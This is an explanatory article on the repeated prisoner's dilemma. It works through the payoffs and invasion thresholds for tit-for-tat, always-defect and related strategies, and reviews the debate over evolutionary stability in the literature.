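# When tit-for-tat resists greedy players in repeated games, and when defection takes over

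## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the strategies that meet in it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier moves. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it to model cooperation between parties when nobody can force them to keep a bargain. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A population of tit-for-tat players can resist players who always defect if the games last long enough, but a population of defectors can also resist a lone tit-for-tat player. Which strategy prevails therefore depends on the conditions, which researchers have studied extensively through theory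 and experiment.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Its name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker used to explain it to psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept silent.

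### One round

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod (1984), in *The Problem of Cooperation*, the opening chapter of his book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used payoffs that have since become standard:

| Points to the player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

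The letters stand for the reward for mutual cooperation, the sucker's payoff, the temptation to defect and the punishment for mutual defection. Defecting brings 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

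Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this trap. The usual definition adds that R must exceed the average of T and S (here R is 3 and the average is 2.5), since otherwise two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. Axelrod treats the payoffs as already including any weight a player gives to the other's interests. If that weight is large enough to change the order of the four numbers, the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

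### Repetition and the last round

Repeating the game does not sustain cooperation if the players know which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, both players defect in round ten because no later round remains in which a partner could reward or punish them. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Two players who follow this argument, called backward induction, collect 10 points each, while steady cooperation would have earned them 30 each.

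The argument for defecting in every round of a game of known length assumes that each player is certain that the partner is rational, certain that the partner is certain of the same thing, and so on. Each must also expect a defection next round even from a partner who has cooperated in every round so far, which is hard to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance of facing a tit-for-tat player, two rational players can cooperate until shortly before the end. Other outcomes are also possible, including some with very little cooperation. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds.

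Most work on the repeated game avoids the problem by leaving the end open. After each round the same pair plays another with probability w, the continuation probability (some papers write it as δ). The first round is certain, the second takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and the expected number of rounds is

1 + w + w² + w³ + … = 1/(1 − w).

The average game lasts 2 rounds at w = 0.5, 10 at w = 0.9 and 100 at w = 0.99. Individual games vary widely. At w = 0.9, one in ten stops after the first round and about half are over by the end of the seventh. Because w stays the same, a player in round forty can expect as many further rounds as a player in round one, and there is no known final round from which backward induction could start. Axelrod also treats w as a discount factor, the weight a player gives the next round's points relative to this round's, and the calculations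 give the same results either way.

Real dealings do end, and the encyclopedia reports an argument, which it traces to Kavka in 1983, that this is enough to bring the induction back. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure that they will never trade a million million times. If both know of such a limit, they know that they would defect on reaching it, hence also one round earlier, and so on down. But the argument also requires them to know the chance of continuing at every stage. With that knowledge, they could work out the date of their last possible trade, and the game would have a known end. Shopkeepers and customers don't know these chances, and a constant w is a fair approximation to their ignorance.

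### The strategies

A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's first move and the reply to every history that could follow. The simplest strategies do not depend on the history. A player using always-defect defects in every round, and a player using always-cooperate cooperates in every round, whatever the partner does.

A tit-for-tat player needs to remember one round. A player using grim trigger, which Axelrod calls "permanent retaliation", cooperates until the partner first defects and then defects for the rest of the game, so they need to remember only whether the partner has ever defected. If the partner defects in round one and cooperates from then on, a tit-for-tat player defects in round two and cooperates again from round three, while a grim trigger player defects from round two on. Generous tit-for-tat is milder than either because the player forgives a defection with a fixed probability.

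Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-cooperate are nice strategies, meaning that a player who follows one is never the first to defect. A greedy strategy gains by defecting against cooperators. Always-defect is the extreme case, but a player is also greedy if they cooperate most of the time and defect when it seems likely to go unpunished, or if they alternate between cooperating and defecting. A tit-for-tat player may also defect often, but only in response to a defection.

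None of these strategies is best against every partner. The best reply to always-defect is to defect throughout, but the best reply to grim trigger is never to defect, as long as w is high enough for the lost rewards to outweigh a single temptation payoff. Axelrod's first proposition is that if the future matters enough, no strategy is best independently of the other player's strategy. In chess, a player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move, but a player who assumes this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma will defect from the start and provoke the punishment they expected.

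### What the strategies earn

When a tit-for-tat player meets an always-defect player, the first five rounds go like this (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat player's move | C | D | D | D | D | |
| Always-defect player's move | D | D | D | D | D | |
| Points to tit-for-tat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Points to always-defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

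The defector earns 5 points in the first round and only the punishment payoff in each later round. Against an always-cooperate player, it would have earned 5 points in every round, 25 in all, while the cooperator earned none.

For a game of uncertain length, the expected total is the sum of each round's payoff times the probability that the round takes place. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and expect R/(1 − w) each, which is 30 at w = 0.9. Two defectors expect P/(1 − w), or 10. In a mixed pair the defector expects T + wP/(1 − w) = 5 + 9 = 14, and the tit-for-tat player S + wP/(1 − w) = 0 + 9 = 9. With always-cooperate added, the expected totals at w = 0.9 are:

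| Points to the player below, against: | Tit-for-tat | Always-cooperate | Always-defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Grim trigger needs no row of its own, because against these three partners it earns exactly what tit-for-tat earns.

A tit-for-tat player never scores more than its partner in a single game because, as García and Traulsen (2025) explain in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, it never defects more often than its partner. At any point in a game, the tit-for-tat player has defected as many times as its partner had one round earlier. With these payoffs, a player who defects while the other cooperates gains 5 points on the other, and all other rounds leave the difference unchanged. So the partner finishes 5 points ahead if it defects in the last round, and otherwise the two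 finish level.

Yet the same player can earn the most in a population, where scores are totalled over all partners. Suppose five tit-for-tat players and five defectors all play one another once. Each tit-for-tat player expects 4 × 30 points from the other tit-for-tat players and 5 × 9 from the defectors, for a total of 165. Each defector expects 5 × 14 + 4 × 10 = 110. The defectors outscore their partners in every mixed game but finish with lower totals because they earn only 10 in each game against one another. Axelrod's computer tournaments, which tit-for-tat won twice, ranked strategies by totals of this kind.

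### From points to numbers of players

Evolutionary game theory makes predictions from such totals by assuming that more successful strategies become more common, which in biology happens through reproduction. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that this makes game theory easier to apply to animals than to people. Nobody knows how to put money and injury on one scale of human satisfaction, but for animals the payoff of any outcome is its effect on the number of offspring.

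The standard rule calculates a strategy's share of the next generation by multiplying its current share by its average score and dividing by the population's average score. Suppose a large population is half tit-for-tat and half always-defect, and players meet at random. Tit-for-tat averages (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 points, always-defect averages (14 + 10)/2 = 12, and the population averages 15.75. Tit-for-tat's share in the next generation is 0.5 × 19.5/15.75, or about 62 per cent. One generation later it is 74 per cent. In continuous time, the rule becomes the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its score minus the population average.

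Among people, strategies can spread by imitation instead of reproduction, as players copy those who are doing well. How they choose whom to copy matters somewhat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bendor and Swistak's argument that rational players would copy only the highest-scoring strategy, so one that was merely above average would gain no followers. Population size matters too. The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, in which luck averages out. For small populations, modellers often use the Moran process, which García and Traulsen describe. At each step, one player, more likely a successful one, produces a copy of itself, which replaces a player drawn at random. Luck can then let a lower-scoring strategy spread or a higher-scoring one die out.

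### Invasion and evolutionary stability

In a population where nearly everyone uses a native strategy N, a single player arrives with another strategy, M. V(A, B) is the number of points that strategy A earns against strategy B. The newcomer and the natives both play almost only against natives, so M invades if V(M, N) > V(N, N), meaning that it earns more against a native than natives earn against each other. On the figures for w = 0.9, always-defect cannot invade tit-for-tat, because it earns 14 points against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself. Tit-for-tat cannot invade always-defect either, because it earns 9 points against always-defect, while always-defect earns 10 against itself.

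Failure to invade leaves open the possibility of a tie, and it was to deal with ties that Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, gave their definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy its two parts. A strategy N is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative M, one of these conditions holds:

1. V(N, N) > V(M, N), or
2. V(N, N) = V(M, N) and V(N, M) > V(M, M).

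Maynard Smith showed a year later where the second condition comes from. If a share p of the population plays N and the rest play M, the average scores are

N: p·V(N, N) + (1 − p)·V(N, M)

M: p·V(M, N) + (1 − p)·V(M, M).

While M is rare, p is close to 1, so the first terms determine which strategy does better. If those terms are equal, the outcome depends on how each strategy does against M. When tit-for-tat and always-defect are the only strategies, both satisfy the first condition at w = 0.9, so both are evolutionarily stable. Maynard Smith allowed for games with more than one stable strategy, in which the population's starting composition determines which one it reaches.

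In a population of tit-for-tat players, an always-cooperate player earns 30 points, as everyone does, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because tit-for-tat earns 30 against always-cooperate and always-cooperate earns 30 against itself. Always-cooperate is therefore a neutral mutant, which means it earns exactly what the established strategy earns. Its numbers change only by chance, a process biologists call drift. Selection does not prevent this drift, even though a defector earns 50 points against each always-cooperate player and only 14 against each tit-for-tat player.

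Maynard Smith and Price's simulation of animal fights included two strategies that scored the same when paired with each other or with their own kind. Retaliator fought by harmless conventions unless its opponent attacked dangerously, and Mouse never attacked dangerously. Both averaged 29.0 points in all of these pairings. The paper lists Retaliator as evolutionarily stable because no rival did better, but Retaliator does not meet the stricter definition given a few paragraphs later.

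The difficulty is general in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For any strategy, there is another that makes the same moves against it and against itself, and differs only in what it would do after moves that neither makes. For example, a player who defects first and then copies the partner will defect forever against always-defect and against its own kind. If any strategy can appear as a mutant, every strategy faces some mutant against which it meets neither of Maynard Smith's conditions. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) state a result of this kind in their title, *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, where "pure" means that the strategy involves no randomness. Some neutral mutants do no harm, but others, as García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let in further mutants that the original population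 would have kept out.

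## Proofs that an established tit-for-tat population resists invaders, and their limits

In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton proved that if w is high enough, no rare newcomer, whatever its strategy, can earn more in a population of tit-for-tat players than those players earn with each other. The proof gives the exact value of w at which this becomes true. It does not rule out neutral mutants, which earn the same as the tit-for-tat players.

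### The proof

Infinitely many strategies could invade, but Axelrod and Hamilton reduced them to two by looking at the game from the newcomer's side. A tit-for-tat player remembers only the newcomer's last move, so the newcomer always faces a partner who is about to either cooperate or defect. The chance of another round is always w, so the best move in each situation is the same in every round. A newcomer looking for the highest total can therefore choose one move for each situation and keep to it.

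A tit-for-tat partner cooperates in round one. A newcomer who cooperates whenever the partner is about to cooperate will therefore cooperate for the whole game and earn exactly what a tit-for-tat player earns. A newcomer who defects whenever the partner is about to cooperate will defect in round one, and the partner will defect in round two. If the newcomer also defects in round two, the partner keeps defecting, and the newcomer ends up playing always-defect. If the newcomer cooperates in round two, the partner will cooperate in round three, as in round one, so the newcomer defects again and keeps alternating between defection and cooperation. If neither always-defect nor this alternation earns more than tit-for-tat, no strategy does.

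Against a tit-for-tat player, another tit-for-tat player expects R/(1 − w) and an always-defect player T + wP/(1 − w), as before. An alternating player expects

T + wS + w²T + w³S + … = (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Always-defect cannot invade if R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Alternation cannot invade if R/(1 − w) ≥ (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w² gives R + wR ≥ T + wS, and so

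w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit-for-tat resists every invader when w is at least as large as both fractions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3. Games must then last at least three rounds on average.

| Points against a tit-for-tat player | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 2/3 | w = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 30.0 |
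| Always-defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Alternation | 6.0 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 26.3 |

At w = 0.6, tit-for-tat resists always-defect, but players who alternate between defection and cooperation can still invade. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates gains T − R = 2 points in one round and loses R − S = 3 in the next, which takes place with probability w. On average, this gains more than it loses when 3w is less than 2, and at w = 0.6 it is 1.8. An alternating player repeats this cycle every two rounds. A player who always defects gains the same 2 points at first but loses R − P = 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is 1.5, so the expected loss is 3 points, which exceeds the gain.

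Tit-for-tat punishes defection mildly. At w = 0.9, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation loses 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 of a point out of 30. Grim trigger players punish more harshly, and a population of them needs a w of only 1/2, because a player who has defected once never gets another chance to exploit them. If R did not exceed the average of T and S, as the game requires, (T − R)/(R − S) would be 1 or more, and alternating between defection and cooperation would be profitable however long the game was expected to last.

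Defectors can invade a population of cooperators who never retaliate, however long the games last. In a population of always-cooperate players, the natives earn R/(1 − w) and a defector earns T/(1 − w). The defector's lead grows as games get longer, from 20 points at w = 0.9 to 200 at w = 0.99. Retaliation also has to be prompt. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it never punishes a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating. That player earns 5 and 3 points in turn, for a total of 40.5 at w = 0.9, while the natives earn 30 from each other.

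A population of defectors also resists single newcomers, at every w, because a partner who always defects gives nobody more than P in any round. The theorem therefore doesn't show that tit-for-tat has an advantage over always-defect. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that reciprocators first gain a foothold through kinship or by arriving in clusters.

### Escaping retaliation

A tit-for-tat player can retaliate only if it meets the same partner again and recognises it. If nobody recognises a defector, tit-for-tat players treat it as a new partner in every round, and it earns 5 points each time it meets one. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that animals unable to tell many individuals apart could still cooperate by staying with one partner or by meeting in a fixed place. They noted that small cleaner fish remove parasites from larger fish on reefs and along coasts, where the same animals live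 side by side, but that nobody knew of such arrangements in the open sea.

The chance of another meeting, w, falls when a partner nears the end of its life. At w = 0.9 a single defection loses 0.7 of a point, but if illness cuts w to 0.5, it gains 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Axelrod and Hamilton conjectured that both partners would then become less cooperative, and that this might explain why bacteria that live harmlessly in a healthy gut can help to cause sepsis after the gut is perforated. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that the 1981 article mentioned a wide range of species but gave no specific evidence for its biological applications and proposed no decisive tests.

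Defectors can also lower w themselves by leaving. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) reviews models of "free riders" who defect and move on as soon as the partner stops cooperating. Their success depends on how long they take to find the next victim. Suppose the search takes two rounds and nobody earns anything while searching. A free rider who leaves after one round earns 5 points every three rounds, or 1.67 per round. Tit-for-tat players, who must also search when a partnership ends, earn more if their partnerships last over 2.5 rounds on average. If the search takes only half a round, the free rider earns 3.33 points per round, which is more than each of two cooperators would earn even if they never parted.

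Brembs reports that Enquist and Leimar found the same pattern in their 1993 model. The shorter the search, the longer partnerships had to last for tit-for-tat to be stable, and below a certain search time no partnership length was enough. Dugatkin and Wilson's 1991 model of a roaming defector also had an intermediate range, in which roamers and tit-for-tat players coexisted.

Players can respond by watching how others behave. In a model by Pollock and Dugatkin, a player using "observer tit-for-tat" defects at once against anyone they have seen defect on somebody else, and otherwise plays ordinary tit-for-tat. According to Brembs, this strategy beat ordinary tit-for-tat only when w was fairly low and defectors were common enough. When w is high, victims can punish defectors themselves, so observation adds little. Even where observation helped, it reduced the number of roaming defectors but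 did not eliminate them.

### Starting afresh after a defection

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study a game that starts over whenever the two players make different moves. Each player follows a fixed list of moves and then repeats the last one indefinitely, unless a restart sends both players back to the top of their lists. A restart resembles leaving a bad partner for a new one who knows nothing about the past. The players discount later rounds by a factor γ, which has the same role as w.

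Cooperation from the first round cannot survive under these rules, because a defector earns 5 points, the relationship restarts, and the defector earns 5 again. Stable cooperation requires both players to defect for the first few rounds of every relationship, so that restarting lowers a defector's payoff. The paper calls this a hazing period. If it lasts one round, a player who defects later gains 2 points at once and loses 2γ by repeating the opening, which is never enough to deter them. If it lasts two rounds, the loss is 2γ + 2γ², which exceeds the gain once γ is above about 0.62.

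At γ = 0.9, two players who defect twice and then cooperate earn 26.2 points each, while an always-defect player earns 22.0 against either of them. The two players would have earned 30 each by cooperating from the start, so protecting themselves against players who break off relationships lowers each one's score by 3.8 points.

A longer hazing period deters players who are less patient. As it lengthens, the required γ falls towards (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2. This is also the value of w at which tit-for-tat becomes safe from always-defect, because a very long hazing period amounts to permanent punishment.

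Always-defect remains stable too, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. With lists of three moves and γ = 0.9, the paper's formula implies that everyone ends up defecting if always-defect players outnumber those who defect twice and then cooperate by more than 1.42 to 1. With longer lists and more patient players, the share of starting points that lead to universal defection shrinks towards zero. But populations do not usually settle on the shortest hazing period that would suffice. When Russell and colleagues simulated lists of seven moves from 100,000 starting points, the largest groups of starting points led to longer hazing periods, because a player who cooperates as early as possible is exploited by those who still defect at that stage.

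Some restarts may happen by accident, even when the players agree. With the standard payoffs, cooperation can then be stable only if the chance of an accidental restart in each round is below (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2, and the required γ rises. The set of starting points that lead to universal defection also no longer shrinks to nothing. Tit-for-tat is absent from the model because the players can answer a defection only by starting again. The paper therefore concerns a substitute for retaliation, and an inefficient one, since even two honest players have to go through the hazing.

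### The dispute over "stable"

Axelrod and Hamilton called tit-for-tat evolutionarily stable, although their inequality permits ties that Maynard Smith's second condition excludes. In 1987, Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that no pure strategy is stable in the stricter sense, which seemed to contradict Axelrod and Hamilton's claim. Bendor and Swistak reconciled the two claims in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), which continued their 1995 work.

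Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, lists the competing definitions of stability. All of them require that no mutant M earn more against the natives N than the natives earn against each other. They differ in what else they require when M earns exactly as much.

| Definition | Further condition if M ties with the natives | Can a strategy in the repeated game meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
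| Axelrod's "collective stability" | None | Yes |
| Bendor and Swistak | V(N, M) ≥ V(M, M) | Yes |
| Maynard Smith | V(N, M) > V(M, M) | No |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | V(N, K) ≥ V(M, K) for every strategy K | No |

Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition brings in a third strategy, K, because two strategies that tie with each other may do differently against somebody else. Brembs illustrates the point with a tit-for-tat population that players of tit-for-two-tats and suspicious tit-for-tat enter together. A suspicious player defects in round one and copies the partner from then on. At w = 0.9 the expected totals are:

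| Points to the player below, against: | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

In round two, a tit-for-tat player copies the suspicious player's opening defection, while the suspicious player copies the tit-for-tat player's opening cooperation. They continue to take turns defecting, so the tit-for-tat player earns 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for an expected total of 4.5/0.19 = 23.7 points. A tit-for-two-tats player does not retaliate after the first defection, so both players cooperate from round two onward, and the tit-for-two-tats player's expected total is 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 points.

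Tit-for-two-tats therefore earns more than tit-for-tat as long as some suspicious players are present. The difference is only about 0.03 of a point when suspicious players make up 1 per cent of the population, but it always favours tit-for-two-tats. This lets tit-for-two-tats spread without relying on chance, whereas always-cooperate can spread in a tit-for-tat population only by random drift.

Tit-for-two-tats does better than tit-for-tat against the suspicious player when w is greater than (T − R)/(R − S), the same threshold tit-for-tat needs to keep out alternating players. Above this threshold, here 2/3, restoring cooperation is worth giving up a temptation payoff, which deters alternating players but also favors the more forgiving tit-for-two-tats. So whenever w is comfortably high enough for Axelrod and Hamilton's proof, tit-for-two-tats can invade a tit-for-tat population if suspicious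 players are present.

Cooperation continues when tit-for-two-tats takes over, because its players cooperate with one another just as tit-for-tat players do. But the population becomes easier to exploit. Suspicious players earn 32 points against tit-for-two-tats players, more than those players earn from each other, and alternating players earn 40.5.

Boyd and Lorberbaum proved their result for any pure strategy as long as w exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with the standard payoffs. Lorberbaum extended it in 1994 to strategies that involve chance. The result also applies to always-defect, since suspicious tit-for-tat is a neutral mutant in a population of defectors. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* adds a third strategy, which cooperates twice before copying its partner. At w = 0.9, suspicious tit-for-tat earns 32 points against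 it because the two settle into cooperation, while always-defect earns only 17.6. Universal defection can therefore break down in the same way as universal tit-for-tat.

### How large an invasion a population can survive

Bendor and Swistak's condition is weaker than Maynard Smith's. It requires the natives to survive any small enough invasion, even by several strategies at once, but not to eliminate every invader. Tit-for-tat meets it when w is above 2/3. Tit-for-two-tats shows why this is compatible with Boyd and Lorberbaum's result. In a population made up mostly of tit-for-tat players, suspicious players earn about 26.3 points while the others earn about 30, so the suspicious players die out unless mutation keeps replacing them. Tit-for-two-tats then ties with tit-for-tat again and stops spreading, so a small, single invasion leaves most of the natives in place. A steady supply of suspicious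 mutants would let tit-for-two-tats gradually replace them.

This weaker kind of stability is common. If w is large enough, strategies that produce any level of cooperation, from none to complete, can have it. To compare how stable these strategies are, Bendor and Swistak calculated each one's minimal stabilising frequency, the smallest share of the population at which no mixture of other strategies can drive the natives out. A strategy with a lower minimal frequency can survive a larger invasion.

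No strategy can withstand every invading group as large as itself, so the natives always need at least half of the population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nice strategies that always answer a defection with an immediate defection, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, come close to this minimum as w approaches 1. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and always-defect is the least robust. This supports part of Axelrod's case for retaliatory cooperation, but it doesn't favor tit-for-tat over other strategies of this kind.

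The guarantee is weaker over long periods. Neutral mutants can enter in small groups, one after another, until the original strategy makes up less than half of the population. A further invasion can then overthrow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may easily happen in biology, where the number of generations is often large compared with the population. The results also do not apply to tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes, because even a tiny group of tit-for-tat players who make fewer mistakes can displace them.

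### How mistakes can restore strict stability

Neutral mutants differ from the natives only in situations that never arise. If every player sometimes makes a mistake, every situation arises sooner or later, and each difference between two strategies affects their scores. Boyd (1989) used this in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* to show that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that only a mistake could produce.

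Tit-for-tat fails this test. Suppose that w = 0.9 and one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. If the other player retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the retaliator can expect 26.3 points from then on. If the other player cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes and that player can expect 30. This is again a comparison between alternation and steady cooperation, so forgiving the mistake earns more points whenever w is above 2/3.

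Boyd found that a modified version of tit-for-tat passes. Leimar and McNamara give "contrite tit-for-tat" as an example of a strategy that is stable when players make mistakes. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without defecting again. By retaliating, the wronged player earns 5 points and then returns to mutual cooperation, for a total of 5 + 27 = 32 if no further mistakes occur, compared with 30 for forgiving at once. The player who made the mistake also does better by accepting the punishment immediately, which brings 0 + 27 = 27 points, than by defecting for one more round and accepting it afterwards, which brings 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3.

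Lorberbaum and colleagues (2002), in *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, argued that the earlier impossibility results depended on players who were "too perfect". They assumed that a player can never cooperate with a probability below some small number e or above 1 − e, whatever has happened before. When e is small enough, they found, exactly three strategies that remember only the previous round are evolutionarily stable:

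- Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov: usually cooperate if both players made the same move in the previous round, and otherwise usually defect.
- Grudge: usually cooperate only if both players cooperated in the previous round.
- Always-defect, with occasional accidental cooperation.

Tit-for-tat is not among them. Win-stay, lose-shift also fails to resist defectors under some payoffs. It cooperates every other round against a player who always defects, so the defector alternately earns 5 points and 1 point. At w = 0.9 and without mistakes, the defector's total is 31.1 points, slightly more than the 30 that win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the strategy is stable only if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost and mistakes are rare. The players must also move at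 the same time. If they take turns, no cooperative strategy with a memory of one round is evolutionarily stable.

In another model, from *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, mistakes stabilise some conditionally cooperative strategies only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high compared with its cost.

Mistakes strengthen universal defection in the same way. Without them, a suspicious tit-for-tat player among defectors scores the same as an always-defect player, so it can persist until a cooperator appears. If defectors sometimes cooperate by accident, the suspicious player copies that move in the next round and earns 0 points where an always-defect player would have earned 1. Selection then removes the suspicious players before there are enough of them to help a cooperator.

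## How many reciprocators it takes to displace defectors

Defectors keep out a lone tit-for-tat player at every w, because that player scores P − S less than they do in the first round and never recovers the difference. It totals 9 points to the defectors' 10 at w = 0.9, and 99 to their 100 at w = 0.99.

The first-round loss to a defector stays at one point as w rises, but the reward for meeting another reciprocator grows. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points more than two defectors at w = 0.9 and 200 points more at w = 0.99, so a few such meetings can make up for many of these losses. The number of reciprocators needed depends on whether they meet at random or seek each other out.

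### Random meetings

Suppose that a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and players meet at random. At w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player's average score f and a defector's average score g are

f = 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

g = 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

In the replicator equation, a strategy's growth rate is its lead over the population average, which for tit-for-tat is f − [xf + (1 − x)g] = (1 − x)(f − g). Its share therefore changes at the rate

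dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g).

The payoff to tit-for-tat minus the payoff to defection, f − g, is 17x − 1, where x is the share of the population playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if x is above 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent, and declines if x is below it. At exactly 1/17 the two strategies earn the same, but any small disturbance pushes the population towards all tit-for-tat or all defection.

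The table follows two populations, one on each side of this threshold, from generation to generation.

| Generation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat, starting below 1/17 | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Tit-for-tat, starting above 1/17 | 7.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 12.8% | 23.5% | 65.8% | 98.3% |

Both populations change slowly at first because the two strategies earn almost the same near the threshold. When 7 per cent of players use tit-for-tat, they average 10.47 points and defectors average 10.28. The lead widens as reciprocators meet one another more often, and tit-for-tat grows from under a quarter of the population to nearly two-thirds between generations 20 and 25.

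*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) lists three generic outcomes for two strategies under the replicator equation: one strategy always does better, the two settle into a stable mixture, or each is stable once it is common. Tit-for-tat and always-defect can't form a stable mixture, because a rare tit-for-tat player would have to outscore the defectors, and P is always greater than S. So either defectors always do better, or tit-for-tat does better only above a threshold share of the population.

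To find the threshold for any w, it helps to multiply all totals by 1 − w, as García and Traulsen do, which puts them on the scale of a single round. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a tit-for-tat player then earns R and a defector (1 − w)T + wP. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player earns (1 − w)S + wP and another defector P. Tit-for-tat's lead in the first case must balance its deficit in the second:

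x*[R − (1 − w)T − wP] = (1 − x*)(1 − w)(P − S).

Solving for x* gives

x* = (1 − w)(P − S) / [R − (1 − w)T − wP + (1 − w)(P − S)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share of reciprocators needed for tit-for-tat to spread simplifies to (1 − w)/(3w − 1). This threshold is 1/17 at w = 0.9 and 1/3 at w = 2/3. At w = 1/2 it reaches 1, so tit-for-tat cannot spread in any mixed population. When w is below 1/2, a defector earns more than a tit-for-tat player whatever the share of each.

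The threshold is calculated for only two strategies. At w = 0.6 it is 1/2, so a population that starts with 60 per cent tit-for-tat players will eliminate its defectors. But players who alternate between defection and cooperation can then invade, because tit-for-tat resists them only when w is at least 2/3. The threshold is higher for generous reciprocators, because they lose more to each defector. Experimenters have used similar thresholds to predict when people will cooperate.

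### Meeting in clusters

A new strategy is unlikely to make up 6 per cent of a large population when it first appears. Axelrod (1984) showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that it doesn't have to if its users meet one another more often than they would under random pairing. Suppose tit-for-tat players have a fraction p of their interactions with each other and the rest with defectors. At w = 0.9, their average score is 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors almost never meet the group, so they score 10. Tit-for-tat does better if 21p > 1, or p > 1/21, which is about 4.8 per cent.

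The general condition is

pR + (1 − p)[(1 − w)S + wP] > P,

which gives

p > (1 − w)(P − S) / [R − (1 − w)S − wP].

With the standard payoffs, p must exceed (1 − w)/(3 − w).

| w | Average number of rounds | Threshold share with random pairing | Minimum p for a small cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | none | 3/13 |
| 0.5 | 2 | none | 1/5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
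| 0.9 | 10 | 1/17 | 1/21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1/197 | 1/201 |

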